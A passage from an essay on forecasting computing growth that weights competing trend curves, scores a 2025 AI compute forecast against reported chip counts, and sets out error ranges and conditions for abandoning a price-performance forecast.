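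In the random walk model, a longer record reduces forecast error by shrinking the τ²/m term. Farmer and Lafond found that errors fell about as much as predicted when they used up to 16 yearly changes instead of five. A longer record helps only if the growth rate stays much the same, and computing's growth rate before 1945 is weak evidence of its rate today.

### Weighing several curves

The central forecast so far has been an exponential, but a forecaster can't be sure of that shape either, and the choice of curve can matter more than its constants. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows this for the equipment that makes hydrogen from water. Even with the same learning rate, its forecasts differ substantially depending on whether learning is shared across designs and regions. It concludes that no single model is right for every case.

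A forecaster can run each model separately and combine the results with weights, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) does for dates when AI might automate coding. The weights should depend on how well each model has forecast data not used to fit it.

The four curves fitted to twentieth-century data can serve as an example, because their forecasts can already be compared with the average AI chip of 2025. The curves start with equal weights. The standard deviation for a forecast 25 years ahead is set at one order of magnitude, which is roughly what Farmer and Lafond's formula gives. Each weight is then multiplied by e^(−z²/2), where z is the curve's error in orders of magnitude, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent.

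| Curve | Miss for 2025, with 8-bit numbers | New weight | Gain from 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 220 times too low | 6% | 27 |
| Two-piece exponential | 1.8 times too low | 90% | 100 |
| Double exponential | 290 times too high | 4% | 4,000 |

The hyperbola's weight falls below one in a billion. Counting 32-bit numbers instead lowers the double exponential's weight to one per cent and raises the plain exponential's to 19 per cent. These figures come from a single outcome, so they are rough.

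The forecaster should not then average the three gains, because two-thirds of the weighted average of about 270 comes from a curve with a weight of four per cent. It would be more honest to report that a gain of around 100 is by far the most likely of the three, with a small chance of a gain in the thousands. Each curve also needs its own error range, because shocks would cause deviations even from a curve with the right shape.

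The weighting covers only the four curves on the list, so if growth is about to follow a different pattern, all the weights are wrong.

### A compute forecast and its score

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) was written for the AI 2027 scenario about rapid progress in AI. It predicts that the world's total stock of AI computing power will grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

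Dean builds this rate from two parts. Chips improve 1.35-fold a year for a given area of silicon, and the area produced grows 1.65-fold. Growth in area depends on two bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expects the raw capacity of each to double every year, and divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Wafers were not expected to limit production before the end of 2027, but after that they would slow growth in production to about 1.25-fold a year. Because the forecast states its parts separately, a reader can find out which one was wrong if it fails.

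The forecast also gave figures for the end of each year, including 18 million H100 equivalents for 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports more than 15 million in early January, so the forecast was at most about a fifth too high.

But the summary table contains only single numbers, so nobody can say whether a miss of a fifth is good or bad by the forecast's own standard. A count of 15 million would have been a warning if Dean had given a range of 16 to 20 million, but no surprise if the range had been 10 to 30 million.

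AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, then graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Compute growth was mostly on pace, with a possible exception for the largest training run. Progress on all the quantitative measures was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace when averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, partly because seven of the 15 were about compute. The organisation published both figures but preferred the first, and it uses such scores to adjust its later forecasts.

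Epoch AI handled uncertainty better in a projection of how many AI models developers will train with more than 10²⁶ operations. The projection gives about 10 models by 2027 in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. Each scenario has its own 80 per cent interval for inputs such as price-performance and the length of training runs, so readers can see how much of the spread comes from the choice of scenario and how much from the inputs.

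### When to give up the forecast

A forecast of price-performance could combine these practices. It might use Epoch AI's measure, in constant dollars, and a central growth rate of 49 per cent a year. With 30 years of data, a K of 0.32 and correlated shocks, the gain from the end of 2025 would have these 95 per cent ranges:

| End of year | Central forecast | 95% range | Gain under Kurzweil's formula |
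|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.3 | 0.8 to 14 | 11 |
| 2030 | 7.3 | 1.0 to 53 | 56 |
| 2035 | 54 | 2.5 to 1,200 | 4,000 |

The forecaster should state with the forecast that it assumes chip production keeps growing at close to its recent pace, profit margins and memory prices stay close to their 2025 levels, and no war or embargo stops production in Taiwan. If production growth slows to a doubling each year, the forecaster should switch to the 26 per cent that the experience curve implies. The assumption about memory prices is already in doubt, since contract prices nearly tripled during 2026.

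If the conditions hold, either no net progress or a gain of more than 53-fold by the end of 2030 would be reason to abandon the forecast. A 56-fold gain, as in Kurzweil's formula, would be the first clear sign that the acceleration had returned. An 11-fold gain by 2028 would suggest the same, but it is within the forecast range.

A few quarters of slow growth would not be enough to show that the trend has changed. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. The slowdown could be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Comparing whole generations of chips is a better test.

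### Does the range only describe the past?

Modis would probably object that all these ranges come from past errors, and that without a law nothing guarantees that future errors will be the same size. That is true, but it is Hume's problem of induction again, and it applies equally to a forecast from the logistic curve.

A forecast range depends on a weaker assumption than the double-exponential trend does. Kurzweil has to assume that the doubling time will keep shrinking along a particular curve. A forecaster who gives a range assumes only that forecast errors will be about as large as they were for dozens of technologies in the past. Farmer and Lafond tested that assumption by scoring their forecasts on years they had left out of the fit, and it passed. Modis's error estimates have weaker support because they come from simulated S-curves.

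His objection is much stronger over long periods. Most of the tests cover at most 20 years, and few technologies have records long enough to test more. In 2005, Kurzweil forecast 44 years ahead, to 2049. Of the 53 technologies, only American milk has a long enough record to test a forecast that far ahead.
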